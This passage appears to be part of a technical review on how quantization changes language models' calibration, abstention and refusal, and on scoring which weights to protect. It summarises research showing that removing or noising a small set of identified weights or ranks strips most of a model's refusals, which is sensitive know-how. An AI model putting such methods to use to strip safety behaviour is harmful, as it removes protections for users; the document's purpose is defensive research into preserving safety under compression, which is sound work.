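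Error-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the confidence values. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

Suppose a model answers ten two-option questions. Its confidence is 80% on five answers, and four of those are right. Its confidence is 60% on the other five, and three of those are right. The table compares this model with two hypothetical versions that give the same ten answers.

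| | Original | Sharpened build | Reordered build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five surer answers | 80% sure, 4 right | 94% sure, 4 right | 80% sure, 3 right |
| Five less sure answers | 60% sure, 3 right | 69% sure, 3 right | 60% sure, 4 right |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| ECE | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.200 | 0.214 | 0.240 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

In the sharpened build, the errors have doubled every logit. Dividing all the logits by one number, called the temperature, reverses this, and a temperature of 2 restores the original confidences exactly. In the reordered build, a right answer and a wrong one have traded places, so the model now doubts the right one and trusts the wrong one. The best temperature lowers this build's ECE only from 0.20 to 0.14. AUROC stays at 0.38, because with two options no temperature can change the order of the answers. (With more options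 it can, though usually not by much.)

There is a strong reason to protect particular weights only if compression changes how the model's answers rank by confidence. That change loses information about which answers deserve doubt, and rescaling the confidence afterwards can't restore it. If compression changes confidence uniformly, a developer can undo the change with one stored number, even if it comes from a few identifiable places such as entropy neurons, which alter how spread out the probabilities are but hardly change their order.

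In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) give an example of a simple correction that reduces calibration error. The raw confidence of an 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B had an ECE of 0.181 on multiple-choice questions. After they fitted a logistic curve on half of the questions, ECE on the other half was 0.032. The copy was still poor at flagging its own errors, with an AUROC of 0.682. The correction could not improve this because a rising curve doesn't change how answers are ranked by confidence.

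### GPTQ and the probability of the true answer

In an early study, *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) used GPTQ to compress models from four families to 4 bits, in groups of 128 weights, and tested them on six multiple-choice datasets. Their most detailed figures are for HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible of four continuations. The figures below are percentages, and the arrows run from the original model to the GPTQ-compressed one.

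| Model | Accuracy of original | Probability of the true answer | Confidence in the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7.1B | 46.5 | 46.2 → 45.2 | 96.3 → 96.3 |
| OPT-6.7B | 50.5 | 50.4 → 49.8 | 96.5 → 96.5 |
| LLaMA-7B | 56.9 | 56.8 → 53.7 | 96.8 → 96.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3 | 61.1 → 59.7 | 96.9 → 96.9 |

All four models assigned significantly less probability to the true answer after quantization, but their confidence in the answers they chose hardly changed, staying near 95% even when they were wrong. In the original models, the average probability of the true answer nearly equals accuracy (first two numeric columns). This is because a model that puts about 96% of its probability on one continuation gives the true answer about 96% when it chooses correctly and almost nothing when it doesn't. The drop in the true answer's probability after quantization therefore probably means mostly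 that the models got more questions wrong.

This also accounts for much of the rise in calibration error. LLaMA-7B's error on HellaSwag rose by 4.1 points from 37.8, about what one would expect if accuracy fell by about three points and confidence did not change. But on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the error fell by 2.9 points for BLOOM-560M and by 3.5 for OPT-125M.

Proskurina and colleagues also grouped the HellaSwag questions by how confident the original BLOOM and OPT models had been, and found that confidence shifted most where it had been low. The softmax alone would produce this pattern. With two options, an error of 0.4 in the difference between the logits raises a confidence of 50% to 60%, but raises 95% only to 97%. So the finding doesn't show that rounding does more harm to the weights behind doubtful answers. An evaluator who tests only questions the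 original model answered confidently will still see little of the change.

### Calibration error in later models

Later studies found no general rise in calibration error. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, tested Phi-2, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 on five datasets. They quantized the models to 8 bits with LLM.int8() and to 4 bits with NF4, whose sixteen values suit the bell-shaped distribution of typical weights. Adaptive calibration error stayed level or rose in the Qwen models and tended to fall in Mistral-7B. Llama-2-7B had mixed results at 4 bits and better calibration at 8, while Phi-2 was steady at 4 bits and erratic at 8. Rounding should affect calibration more at 4 bits than at 8, so some of these differences are probably noise.

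The largest drop in average confidence that Singh and Sajjad report is 13%, for the 4-bit Llama-2-7B on a test of toxic language. Its accuracy on that test fell by 14%. A model should be less confident when it is less accurate, so a drop like this isn't evidence of damaged calibration.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) provide the missing statistical tests in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*. They ran eight chat models of under two billion weights on five datasets, again with LLM.int8() and NF4, and made 80 comparisons with the 16-bit originals. The 95% interval for the change in ECE excluded zero in 11 comparisons, while chance would produce about four. ECE improved in six of the 11. In 68 of the 80 comparisons, they could rule out a change of more than 0.03 in either direction.

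The largest calibration loss Abbas and colleagues found was in the 4-bit build of SmolLM2-135M, whose ECE on BoolQ rose by 0.154. Even at 16 bits, this model could barely tell "yes" questions from "no" questions. Quantization cut its share of "yes" answers from 58% to 19%, while the correct share was 62%. When they adjusted the model's preference for "yes" by a single constant, fitted on half of the questions and tested on the other half, ECE fell by 0.031 instead of rising. The same method turned the second-largest rise, 0.037 in Llama-3.2-1B, into a fall of 0.008. Llama-3.2-1B has some ability at the task, so a shift in preference between "yes" and "no" can explain calibration loss even in models that aren't just guessing.

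Unlike a change of temperature, a constant shift towards one answer alters which answers the model gives, and raises some confidences while lowering others. But adjusting a single number also corrects this shift, so it is no better a reason to protect weights than a temperature change is.

Whether compression improves or worsens calibration may also depend on a model's training data. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) examined models that match images with text, and found that quantization often improved calibration in those trained on curated data and worsened it in those trained on noisier web data.

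### Whether the doubted answers change

To tell whether a compressed model has low confidence in different answers from the original, one needs AUROC from before and after compression, because ECE can't show this. Few studies report both AUROC values. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) measured them for two small Qwen3 models with simulated round-to-nearest quantization. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) measured them for Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images, and *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Every AUROC in the table comes from token probabilities, and Cacioli's is an unweighted average over four subjects.

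| Study | Model | Formats compared | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | 8-bit → 4-bit | 48.7 → 35.1 | 0.683 → 0.560 |
| Khan and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 8-bit → 4-bit | 67.0 → 61.8 | 0.778 → 0.750 |
| Ferdous | Qwen2-VL-2B | 16-bit → NF4 | 90.4 → 88.8 | 0.95 → 0.80 |
| Cacioli | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 16-bit → Q5_K_M | 67.6 at 16 bits | 0.67 → 0.66 |

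Qwen3-0.6B lost much of its ability to rank its answers, but it also lost 14 points of accuracy, which makes the damage easy to notice. Part of the damage came from a preference for particular answer letters. When Khan and colleagues showed the 4-bit model each question with its options in four different orders and averaged the results, accuracy rose by 12.6 points and ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Some knowledge that seemed lost was therefore still in the model. The larger Qwen3 model lost little accuracy or ranking ability.

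Ferdous's result best fits the worry about hidden damage, since accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. The test used 100 photographs of food, each in a clean version and 18 degraded ones (blurred, darkened, compressed and so on), with four possible labels. The model had to give its answer on one line and its confidence, from 0 to 100, on another. The 16-bit model gave a readable confidence score 99% of the time, but the 4-bit build did so only 64% of the time and often replied with just the name of a dish.

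That change of format may explain some of the fall in AUROC. Ferdous averaged the token probabilities over the answer alone when a reply followed the requested format, but over the whole text when it didn't. If a reply starts with "Beignets", the probability of its first token also depends on how likely the model was to write "Answer:" first. A correct label can then get a low confidence score for reasons unrelated to the photograph. The drop from 0.95 to 0.80 is large enough to take seriously, but it comes from one small model and 100 images, and the test needs repeating with the format held fixed.

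In the same study, the 16-bit model's stated confidence was well calibrated but barely separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Its ECE was 0.011, against 0.053 for token probabilities, but its AUROC was only 0.56, against 0.95 for token probabilities on the same answers. A confidence signal that hardly varies will have a low ECE whenever its value happens to be close to the model's accuracy. For example, a model that says "90%" after every answer and is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026), which proposes a way of choosing quantizer data, also warns that average calibration measures can hide a loss of separation between reliable and unreliable outputs.

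Cacioli tested whether the subjects in which a model's confidence best separates right answers from wrong ones stay the same after quantization. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and in Q5_K_M, a llama.cpp format with more bits than Q4_K_M. Arts had the highest AUROC both times, followed by history, geography and science. The order of four subjects would match by chance about once in 24 tries, and history and geography were only 0.004 apart at 16 bits.

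The subjects ranked very differently after compression when measured by M-ratio, which divides how well confidence separates right from wrong answers (meta-d′) by how well the model performs the task (d′). Arts went from first place at 16 bits (1.54) to last in Q5_K_M (0.61). Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two orders, though the published values give −0.2. Much of the movement comes from the denominator, since d′ for arts was 0.56 at 16 bits and 0.89 in the compressed build. Several of the d′ values are below 0.5, where the ratio is unstable. The model also sampled its tokens at random, so two runs of the same file would have differed somewhat. The AUROC figures are the better guide, and they show no meaningful reordering at this precision.

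### Stated confidence and "I don't know"

Few studies measure stated confidence before and after compression. Tao and colleagues included quantized versions among the 80 models they tested, and they name quantization as a factor in uncertainty estimates. Ferdous gives direct figures, but for images. The AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.61 after quantization, while that of token probability fell. The 0.61 covers only the replies that still contained a confidence number, so it describes a different set of questions. More notably, over a third of the replies from the 4-bit build had no stated confidence at all.

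There is more evidence on abstention, though nearly all of it comes from counting how often a model picks an "unknown" option in a bias test. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) compared 50 quantized versions of Qwen3, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 models with their originals on BBQ. They separated appropriate abstention, on questions the text leaves open, from over-abstention, on questions the text answers. The share of biased answers fell in 26 versions, and over-abstention rose in 20 of those.

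SmolLM2-1.7B changed the most. In a version with 8-bit weights and activations, biased answers fell by 15.1 points, while appropriate abstention rose by 11.3 points and over-abstention by 16.0. The model therefore answered "unknown" on an additional 27% of all questions. Its accuracy barely changed (43.3% to 42.9%), so it lost about as many correct named answers as it gained correct abstentions. The other versions, including those with only the weights rounded, changed far less. Rounding the activations probably caused most of the change. If so, keeping the weights at higher precision would do little to prevent it.

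Qwen3-1.7B changed in the opposite direction when only its weights were reduced to 4 bits. Biased answers rose by 3.2 points and over-abstention fell, in all 11 of BBQ's categories and with all five prompt wordings that Paxton and colleagues tried. Over-abstention moved in the same direction under all five wordings in only 13 of the 50 versions. Chance alone would produce about three, so there is a real effect in some models, but for most of them one prompt isn't enough to tell even its direction.

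*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that in three models, including Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5, the share of "unknown" answers to bias questions fell with every reduction in bits. At 3 bits, Mistral-7B chose the stereotyped answer more often than random guessing would. The results of Marcuzzi and colleagues are consistent with these findings, so the most likely interpretation is that severe rounding of weights reduces abstention, while milder compression can increase or reduce it.

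Measured abstention depends on the scoring method as much as on the model. Abbas and colleagues tested the uncompressed Llama-3.2-1B on BBQ's ambiguous questions. The model chose "unknown" 0.6% of the time when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full wording, each considered alone, and 47.8% of the time when they listed the answers with letters and compared the letters' probabilities. Choosing a listed option also doesn't show that a model would volunteer "I don't know" in an open conversation, and measurements of that before and after quantization are even harder to find.

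If a program decides when to abstain, its threshold needs to be refitted for each build. At a threshold of 65%, the original model in the ten-answer example would give five answers, and the sharpened build would give all ten. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) refitted the threshold for 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of three models, with a target of at most 10% errors on a set of school science questions. Every version met the target, but the share of questions answered was more sensitive to quantization. When confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well, the program has to answer fewer questions to keep its error rate down.

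## Scoring each weight by how much a behaviour depends on it

When a paired test shows that a compressed model refuses or abstains less often than the original, researchers look for the weights responsible. Rounding eight billion weights one at a time and repeating the test after each is impractical, so they express the behaviour as a loss, a number that rises as the behaviour gets worse, and use its slope to estimate how much the behaviour depends on each weight.

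For refusal, the loss can be −log p, where p is the probability that the model refuses after a harmful request. Backpropagation, the procedure used to compute weight updates in training, gives the gradient g, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. One forward and one backward pass per prompt give the slopes for all the weights. The sensitivity score is usually calculated from g, and the weights with the highest scores go into the mask.

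### Four scores

Suppose compression moves a weight from w to w + Δ. A Taylor expansion of the loss gives

L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + gΔ + ½hΔ²

where h is the curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. When Δ is small, gΔ is usually the larger of the two terms. Scores differ mainly in the Δ they assume.

SNIP, a pruning score from 2019, assumes deletion. Setting w to zero means that Δ = −w, so

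SNIP = |w·g|

Scoring weights by the squared gradient, g², means assuming the same change Δ for every weight. On a single prompt, it ranks the weights in the same order as |g|. The squared gradient also approximates the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, whose entry F for a weight measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to that weight. Changing the weight by a small Δ shifts those probabilities by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about ½FΔ², so F can be used in place of the curvature.

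Wanda, another pruning score, needs no gradient. Deleting a weight removes the product w·x from its layer's output on each token, where x is the activation that the weight multiplies. Summing the squares over all tokens and taking the root gives

Wanda = |w|·‖x‖, with ‖x‖ = √(Σₜ xₜ²)

For a single weight, this is exactly how much the layer's output changes. It doesn't tell us whether the change matters to the behaviour.

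The rounding-aware score uses the actual rounding error δ:

Rounding-aware score = |g·δ|

Apart from the absolute value, this is one term of the sum Δb ≈ Σᵢ gᵢeᵢ introduced earlier, with the loss as the behaviour.

All four scores need averaging over many prompts, but gradients with opposite signs can cancel. If a weight has a gradient of +0.4 on one prompt and −0.4 on another, the average is zero although the weight affects the behaviour on both. The usual remedy is to take the absolute value on each prompt before averaging. Squaring also removes the sign, but it ranks weights with rare, large gradients higher. For example, a weight whose gradient is 0.1 on each of ten prompts has a higher average absolute gradient than one whose gradient is 0.6 on a single prompt and zero on the rest (0.10 against 0.06), but a lower average squared gradient (0.010 against 0.036).

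### Deleting a weight and rounding it

The scores can disagree even about three weights. The table rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Gradient g | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Stored value | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Rounding error δ | 0.00 | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| SNIP | 0.080 | 0.035 | 0.136 |
| Squared gradient | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.160 |
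| Rounding-aware score | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

SNIP ranks the weights C, A, B. The squared gradient ranks them B, C, A, and the rounding-aware score C, B, A.

SNIP ranks A above B because deleting A would move it by 0.80. But A already lies on the grid, so rounding leaves it unchanged. Rounding on this grid never moves a weight by more than 0.05, and the Taylor estimate is more reliable for such a small move because the slope has less room to change. SNIP is the natural score for pruning because it estimates the effect of deleting a weight, which quantization rarely does.

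The squared gradient makes more sense when the rounded value of each weight isn't yet known. In a group with step size s, the average size of the rounding error is about s/4 whether the weights are large or small, so |g|·s roughly estimates the damage. The plain squared gradient leaves out s. In the earlier four-weight group, one outlier raised the step from 0.05 to 0.30, which makes the expected errors six times as large without changing any gradient.

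All of these scores leave out whether an error raises or lowers the loss, so they miss errors that offset each other. Here B's error raises the loss by 0.015 and C's lowers it by 0.016, so protecting only C, the top-ranked weight, would make the build worse. Over billions of weights with random signs, removing the largest products makes the total smaller on average, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular build will improve.

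### Scores that use the real rounding error

*Task-Circuit Quantization* (Xiao, Sung and colleagues, 2025) uses rounding error to help choose which weights to protect. The method first quantizes the whole model and records how far each weight moves. It then computes gradients on examples of the task and scores each weight using both its gradient and how far it moved. The highest-scoring weights, usually about 0.35% of the total, stay at 16 bits while GPTQ quantizes the others.

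The trial run only estimates the final errors, because taking out the protected weights slightly changes the adjustments that GPTQ makes to the rest. A weight like A could therefore have no error in the trial and some error in the finished build. Xiao and colleagues recognise that weights near the grid get scores close to zero even when their gradients are large, and they multiply the score by the weight's size to compensate:

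Combined score = |w·g·δ|

Multiplication can't fully solve this problem, because A's score is still zero. Adding a small constant to |δ| would solve it. The extra factor does favour large weights, and C's score goes from 7% higher than B's to about five times B's.

Xiao and colleagues compared seven scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, keeping the rest of the method the same. The table gives MMLU accuracy in per cent. The unquantized model reached 66.5%, while GPTQ without protected weights reached 26.8% at 2 bits and 56.3% at 3 bits.

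| Score | 2 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 33.0 | 59.8 |
| Gradient with its sign | 34.2 | 61.7 |
| Squared gradient | 41.8 | 62.2 |
| Absolute gradient | 42.7 | 62.1 |
| Rounding-aware | 47.8 | 63.2 |
| SNIP | 47.9 | 63.3 |
| Combined | 49.2 | 63.9 |

The low bit widths may explain why SNIP, despite the objection to it, does as well as the rounding-aware score. When the rounding steps are very wide, most weights round to zero, which has the same effect as deleting them. Suppose that a row of weights is normally distributed, that its range spans eight standard deviations and that zero is one of the values they can round to. About 82% of the weights then round to zero at 2 bits, 43% at 3 bits and 21% at 4 bits. The two scores should therefore diverge more at 4 bits, but this comparison has no 4-bit results. It also measures knowledge, and the scores might rank differently on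 refusal.

Other methods apply the Taylor estimate to whole layers. *Beyond Outliers* (2026) describes LLM-MQ, which estimates the loss change from quantizing each matrix and averages the results within a layer. Layer scores are easier to turn into a practical format than scores for millions of scattered weights, but they can't distinguish an important weight from the others in its layer.

### Turning refusal into a loss

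The text used for scoring can matter as much as the formula. At 2 bits, Xiao and colleagues' method reached 48.0% on MMLU's humanities questions with other humanities questions as examples, 37.6% with science and engineering questions, and 31.2% with Wikipedia text. Part of this difference probably comes from GPTQ, since its accuracy at 3 bits also depended heavily on the examples. At 4 bits, the choice of examples changed GPTQ's accuracy on all of MMLU by less than one percentage point.

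The approach to refusal comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They gave Llama-2-7B-chat 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard collection, and collected its refusals. Their loss is the negative log-probability of a refusal given the request. Because the model generated these refusals itself, the loss doesn't also measure how well it imitates someone else's style.

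They also prepared a version with only the opening judgement, such as "I am sorry", which seems better for finding refusal weights. Once a reply has begun with "I can't help with that", the model writes the rest much like any polite explanation, so a loss over the whole reply will also mark weights that serve ordinary fluency. For Wanda, Wei and colleagues similarly counted activations only on the reply, not on the request.

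This kind of loss gives some prompts more weight than others. If the model is choosing between a refusing and a complying first token, and p is the probability of refusing, the gradient of −log p with respect to the difference between their logits has size 1 − p. A request refused with 99% probability contributes 0.01, and one refused with 60% probability contributes 0.40. After squaring, the second request counts 1,600 times as much. Scoring therefore concentrates on borderline requests, which rounding is most likely to flip. But labels also changed on borderline requests in Kaya's almost undamaged 8-bit builds, and a set of blunt requests like AdvBench may contain very few of them. A handful of prompts could then determine much of the ranking. If a build has lost refusals on jailbreak prompts, it makes sense to score weights on jailbreak prompts too.

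The weighting reverses if the loss uses a complying reply as its target. When a model refuses firmly, it gives "Sure" a probability p near zero, so 1 − p is close to 1 and the firmest refusals count most. Studies that report only "a loss on harmful requests" may therefore have used quite different criteria to rank the weights.

*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, ACL 2026) scores weights without a target reply. The model writes its own answer to an AdvBench request, and a second model, Llama Guard 3, gives the probability that the answer is safe. The method differentiates the average of this probability over many requests.

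The difficulty is that picking a token is a jump and has no slope. Qi and colleagues replace each picked token with a blend of all tokens,

softmax((logits + random noise) / τ)

which comes close to a single token when τ is small. A table of tokens that both vocabularies share passes the blend to the judge, and the gradient then runs back through the judge into the model under study. Their score is

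σ·|g|

where σ is the standard deviation of the weights, used as a guess at how far a weight is likely to move.

This score was designed for fine-tuning, but it may also suit rounding well. A group's rounding step depends on the range of its weights, and that range is usually larger when the weights are more spread out. If σ is the spread of the weights around the one being scored, σ·|g| is close to the |g|·s suggested above. The judge is the weaker part, because any systematic mistake it makes enters the gradient. If it labels garbled text safe, for example, the score would credit weights for producing it.

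### Turning stereotypes into a loss

Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, use 128 items from StereoSet to score weights for social bias. Their fairness loss is the gap between an item's stereotyped continuation and its anti-stereotyped one:

L_fair = |CE(stereotyped) − CE(anti-stereotyped)|

CE is cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the continuation. The loss is zero when the model assigns both continuations the same probability. The method computes the gradient of this loss for each item, squares it and averages over the items.

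Because the score squares the gradient, taking the absolute value of the difference d has no effect on the score, except in the rare case that d is exactly zero. The gradient of |d| is the gradient of d, with its sign reversed when d is negative, and the square is the same either way. A weight whose increase makes the stereotype more likely therefore scores the same as one whose increase makes it less likely by the same amount. A high score shows that a weight controls the gap in one direction or the other, but not that it keeps the model fair.

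This is acceptable for protection, because the aim is to keep the gap where it was. At best, though, the compressed model will be as biased as the original. If the full-precision model prefers stereotypes in 70% of pairs, protecting the weights perfectly will keep that figure at 70%. A compressed model that is less biased than its original has changed in a way the scoring was not designed to produce.

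A more serious objection is that the StereoSet loss may identify weights that govern something compression seldom changes. In Marcuzzi and colleagues' tests, 4-bit rounding hardly changed preferences between sentences, but it did change answers to BBQ's ambiguous questions, where the right answer is to abstain. The StereoSet loss does not measure abstention. The negative log-probability of "there is no way to tell" on questions that the text leaves open would be a loss closer to the observed damage.

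The same procedure could work for confidence. Once the answer is fixed, the Brier score varies smoothly with the answer's probability, so it has a usable gradient, whereas ECE jumps when an answer crosses from one bin to the next. None of the scoring studies described here tried a confidence loss.

### Taking out the weights that serve everything

Weights that the whole model depends on will also score highly for refusal. Wei et al. and Al Hakim et al. therefore compute a second score on general text and use it to filter the first.

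Wei and colleagues use set difference. For general ability they score weights on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, after removing the pairs related to safety. Within each row of a matrix, they take the top q% of weights for safety and discard any that are also in the top p% for general ability:

S(p, q) = S_safety(q) − S_general(p)

Wei and colleagues tried many values of p and q, and around 5% worked best for both. The weights left after filtering made up about 3% of Llama-2-chat. Removing them eliminated most of the model's refusals but did little harm to its general ability, whereas removing the top safety weights without the filter badly damaged both. The paper calls single weights "neurons", which can confuse readers used to the ordinary meaning.

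They applied the same idea to ranks. Any matrix is a sum of simple components, each of which turns one pattern of inputs into one pattern of outputs, and the number of components is the matrix's rank. For the refusals, Wei and colleagues record a layer's outputs and find the directions that account for most of them. They do the same for general text. If Πˢ projects onto the safety directions and Πᵘ onto the general ones, the safety-specific part of the matrix W is

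ΔW = (I − Πᵘ)ΠˢW

About 2.5% of the ranks, fewer than 100 out of 4,096, were enough to account for the behaviour. Each rank component involves every weight in the matrix, so a mask that selects individual weights cannot isolate it. Protecting the component would require storing it separately at higher precision and adding it back.

Al Hakim and colleagues subtract instead:

Score = I_behaviour − β·I_general

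Each I is an average squared gradient, and β sets how strongly general importance counts against a weight. The general text is Wikipedia for fairness and Dolly for safety. Dolly is a set of ordinary instructions that resemble AdvBench in form. The method ranks the weights by the sum of their fairness and safety scores.

Three invented weights show what β does.

| Weight | Behaviour | General | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 |
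|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| R | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Q matters most to the behaviour, yet it falls from first place to last as β grows. Set difference is harsher because it removes Q whenever Q is on both lists, however far Q leads on the behaviour.

The effect of a given β also depends on the relative scale of the two losses. The gap between two continuations and the average error on Wikipedia may produce gradients of different sizes, and if one kind is ten times larger, it will almost entirely determine the ranking. Set difference avoids this problem because it compares only positions within each list. Al Hakim and colleagues found that changing β from 0.5 to 1.5 made little difference to Llama-3.1-8B. That is reassuring if both terms were contributing, but the result would be the same if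 the general term were too small to matter.

Adding the scores for the two behaviours can also exclude a weight that matters for only one of them. At β = 1, a weight with a fairness sensitivity of 0.30, no role in safety and a general sensitivity of 0.20 on each text scores 0.10 for fairness and −0.20 for safety. Its total is −0.10, so it does not qualify, although it would have on fairness alone.

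Whether to filter depends on the purpose. Wei and colleagues wanted weights whose removal would affect safety and little else, so they needed a filter. When the goal is to protect safety, there is no need to avoid shared weights, and dropping Q would leave the most influential of the three weights exposed to rounding. Wei and colleagues found large overlaps between the top safety and general weights in some layers, more so in attention than in the MLPs, so filtering could leave a good share of the candidates in those layers unprotected.

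The best argument for filtering is that a quantizer such as AWQ may already protect shared weights, so extra bits on them would be partly wasted. Round-to-nearest does not protect them. A rounding-aware score handles both cases without a second list, because Q's score is small if the quantizer has already made Q's error small, and otherwise Q stays near the top.

### Comparing the scores on refusal

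Qi and colleagues compared several scores by adding random noise to the 1% of weights that each score ranked highest. The more harmful answers the model gives after the noise, the more influence those weights have on refusal. The figures are the percentages of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of requests they had not used for scoring.

| Model | No noise | Random 1% | Wanda | SNIP | Qi and colleagues' score |
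|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, chat version | 15.3 | 15.6 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 59.1 |
| Llama-3-70B, chat version | 16.2 | 16.9 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, chat version | 3.2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before chat training | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.4 | 56.0 | 78.5 |

Their score performs best by a wide margin, but it differs from SNIP in both the judge-based loss and the factor σ, so we can't tell from the table which one helps. In Qwen2.5-14B, where SNIP and Wanda found almost nothing, the loss is the more likely reason, since a model without safety training seldom refuses and the probability of a refusal is a poor guide to what it will do. The rates count only harmful answers, so they don't show whether the noise damaged the model in other ways. They also measure influence on refusal rather than damage from rounding.

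The highest-scoring weights were mostly in the value matrices and MLPs of the middle layers. In mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which send each token through only a few of their many MLPs, they were in the MLPs of the late layers instead. A mask made for one design is therefore unlikely to suit another.

Freezing some weights while fine-tuning the rest is roughly like protecting weights during compression. Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-3-8B on mathematics problems, updating only the 10% of weights with the lowest scores, and its harmful-answer rate rose from 15.0% to 15.6%. When they updated a random 10% instead, it rose to 26.1%. Wei and colleagues had less success with Llama-2-7B-chat. Training it on 100 ordinary instructions produced a harmful-answer rate of 94%, and freezing the top-ranked 67% of the weights reduced that only to 89%.

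The two results are compatible, since Wei and colleagues left a third of the weights free and Qi and colleagues only a tenth, on different models. Compression is closer to Wei and colleagues' experiment, because it changes every weight outside the mask. But rounding errors don't push all the free weights towards compliant answers, as training does. The freezing experiments are therefore a reason to be cautious about small masks, but they don't predict how well those masks will work in a quantized model. Trials of these scores in quantized models give more direct evidence, although in one comparison by Al Hakim and colleagues, neither their score nor SNIP did better on both tests of harmful requests.

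### Why a perplexity ranking may not be enough

Scoring weights separately for each behaviour would be unnecessary if a ranking by perplexity identified the same weights. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested this for reasoning tasks in *Beyond Activation Alignment*. They rounded one layer at a time to 3 bits, kept the others at 16, and measured the change in perplexity on Wikipedia text and in the loss on two sets of questions, GSM8K (school mathematics) and ARC-Challenge (school science). They then compared the layer rankings from each measure using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

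| Rankings compared | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity and mathematics | −0.08 | 0.02 |
| Perplexity and science | −0.20 | 0.38 |
| Mathematics and science | 0.20 | 0.08 |

In Llama-3-8B, the eight layers most important for perplexity and the eight most important for mathematics shared two layers. The model has 32 layers, so two random sets of eight would also share two on average (8 × 8/32).

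Wang and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that allocating bits by perplexity protects the wrong layers. Perplexity is sometimes informative, since the value of 0.38 for Qwen2.5-7B is too high to be chance with 28 layers. All three rankings of each model also agree that the last layer is the most important. Rounding it raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity by 131% and its mathematics loss by 109%, while no other layer raised the mathematics loss by more than 2.2%.

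Much of the order among the remaining layers may be noise. Each measurement used only 64 samples, and rounding a layer to 3 bits lowered the science loss in 24 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers. Rounding is unlikely to have improved three quarters of the layers. Noisy rankings correlate poorly even when the underlying quantities are related, which would also explain why the mathematics and science rankings barely correlate. Still, anyone who uses a perplexity ranking to protect refusal needs evidence that it matches the ranking for refusal, and these results give no reason to expect that it does. Wang and colleagues did not test refusal or bias.

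Researchers often validate new layer scores against perplexity, which makes it easy to overlook whether the scores work for a specific behaviour. In *A KL Lens on Quantization* (2026), the best score had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with the rise in perplexity when one layer at a time was quantized to 8 bits. That is a good result for general language modelling, but it doesn't show whether the score predicts changes in refusal.

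Perplexity is more useful for comparing whole quantizers, though it can understate how much ability a model loses. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) covers 780 comparisons between methods. The method with the better perplexity did worse on a pattern-copying test in only 2.1% of them, and on a retrieval test in 4.0%. However, where perplexity had risen by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, models kept 96% of their copying accuracy but only 55% of their retrieval accuracy.

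Wang and colleagues add the general signal instead of subtracting it. Their layer score is 0.7 times the rise in mathematics loss plus 0.3 times the rise in perplexity, so a layer that matters for both ranks higher. A version for refusal would replace the mathematics loss with a refusal loss. The method needs no gradients, because with only 32 layers one can round each in turn and measure the change in loss. *RAMP* (2026) offers some evidence for such direct measurement, reporting that in image models, changes in output probabilities predicted each layer's accuracy loss better than scores based on weights or gradients did. The method is coarse, however, because protecting a layer means keeping all of its weights at higher precision, including the many that could have been rounded without harm.

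## Tracing refusal and social bias to parts of the network

Sensitivity scores rank weights without explaining how a model comes to refuse. Interpretability researchers instead look for activity inside the network that accompanies refusal, alter it to see whether refusals change, and then try to identify the weights that produce it. This can give a reason for protecting a particular weight. It also lets an evaluator compare a compressed model's internal activity with the original's without judging any replies, although that comparison can miss real damage.

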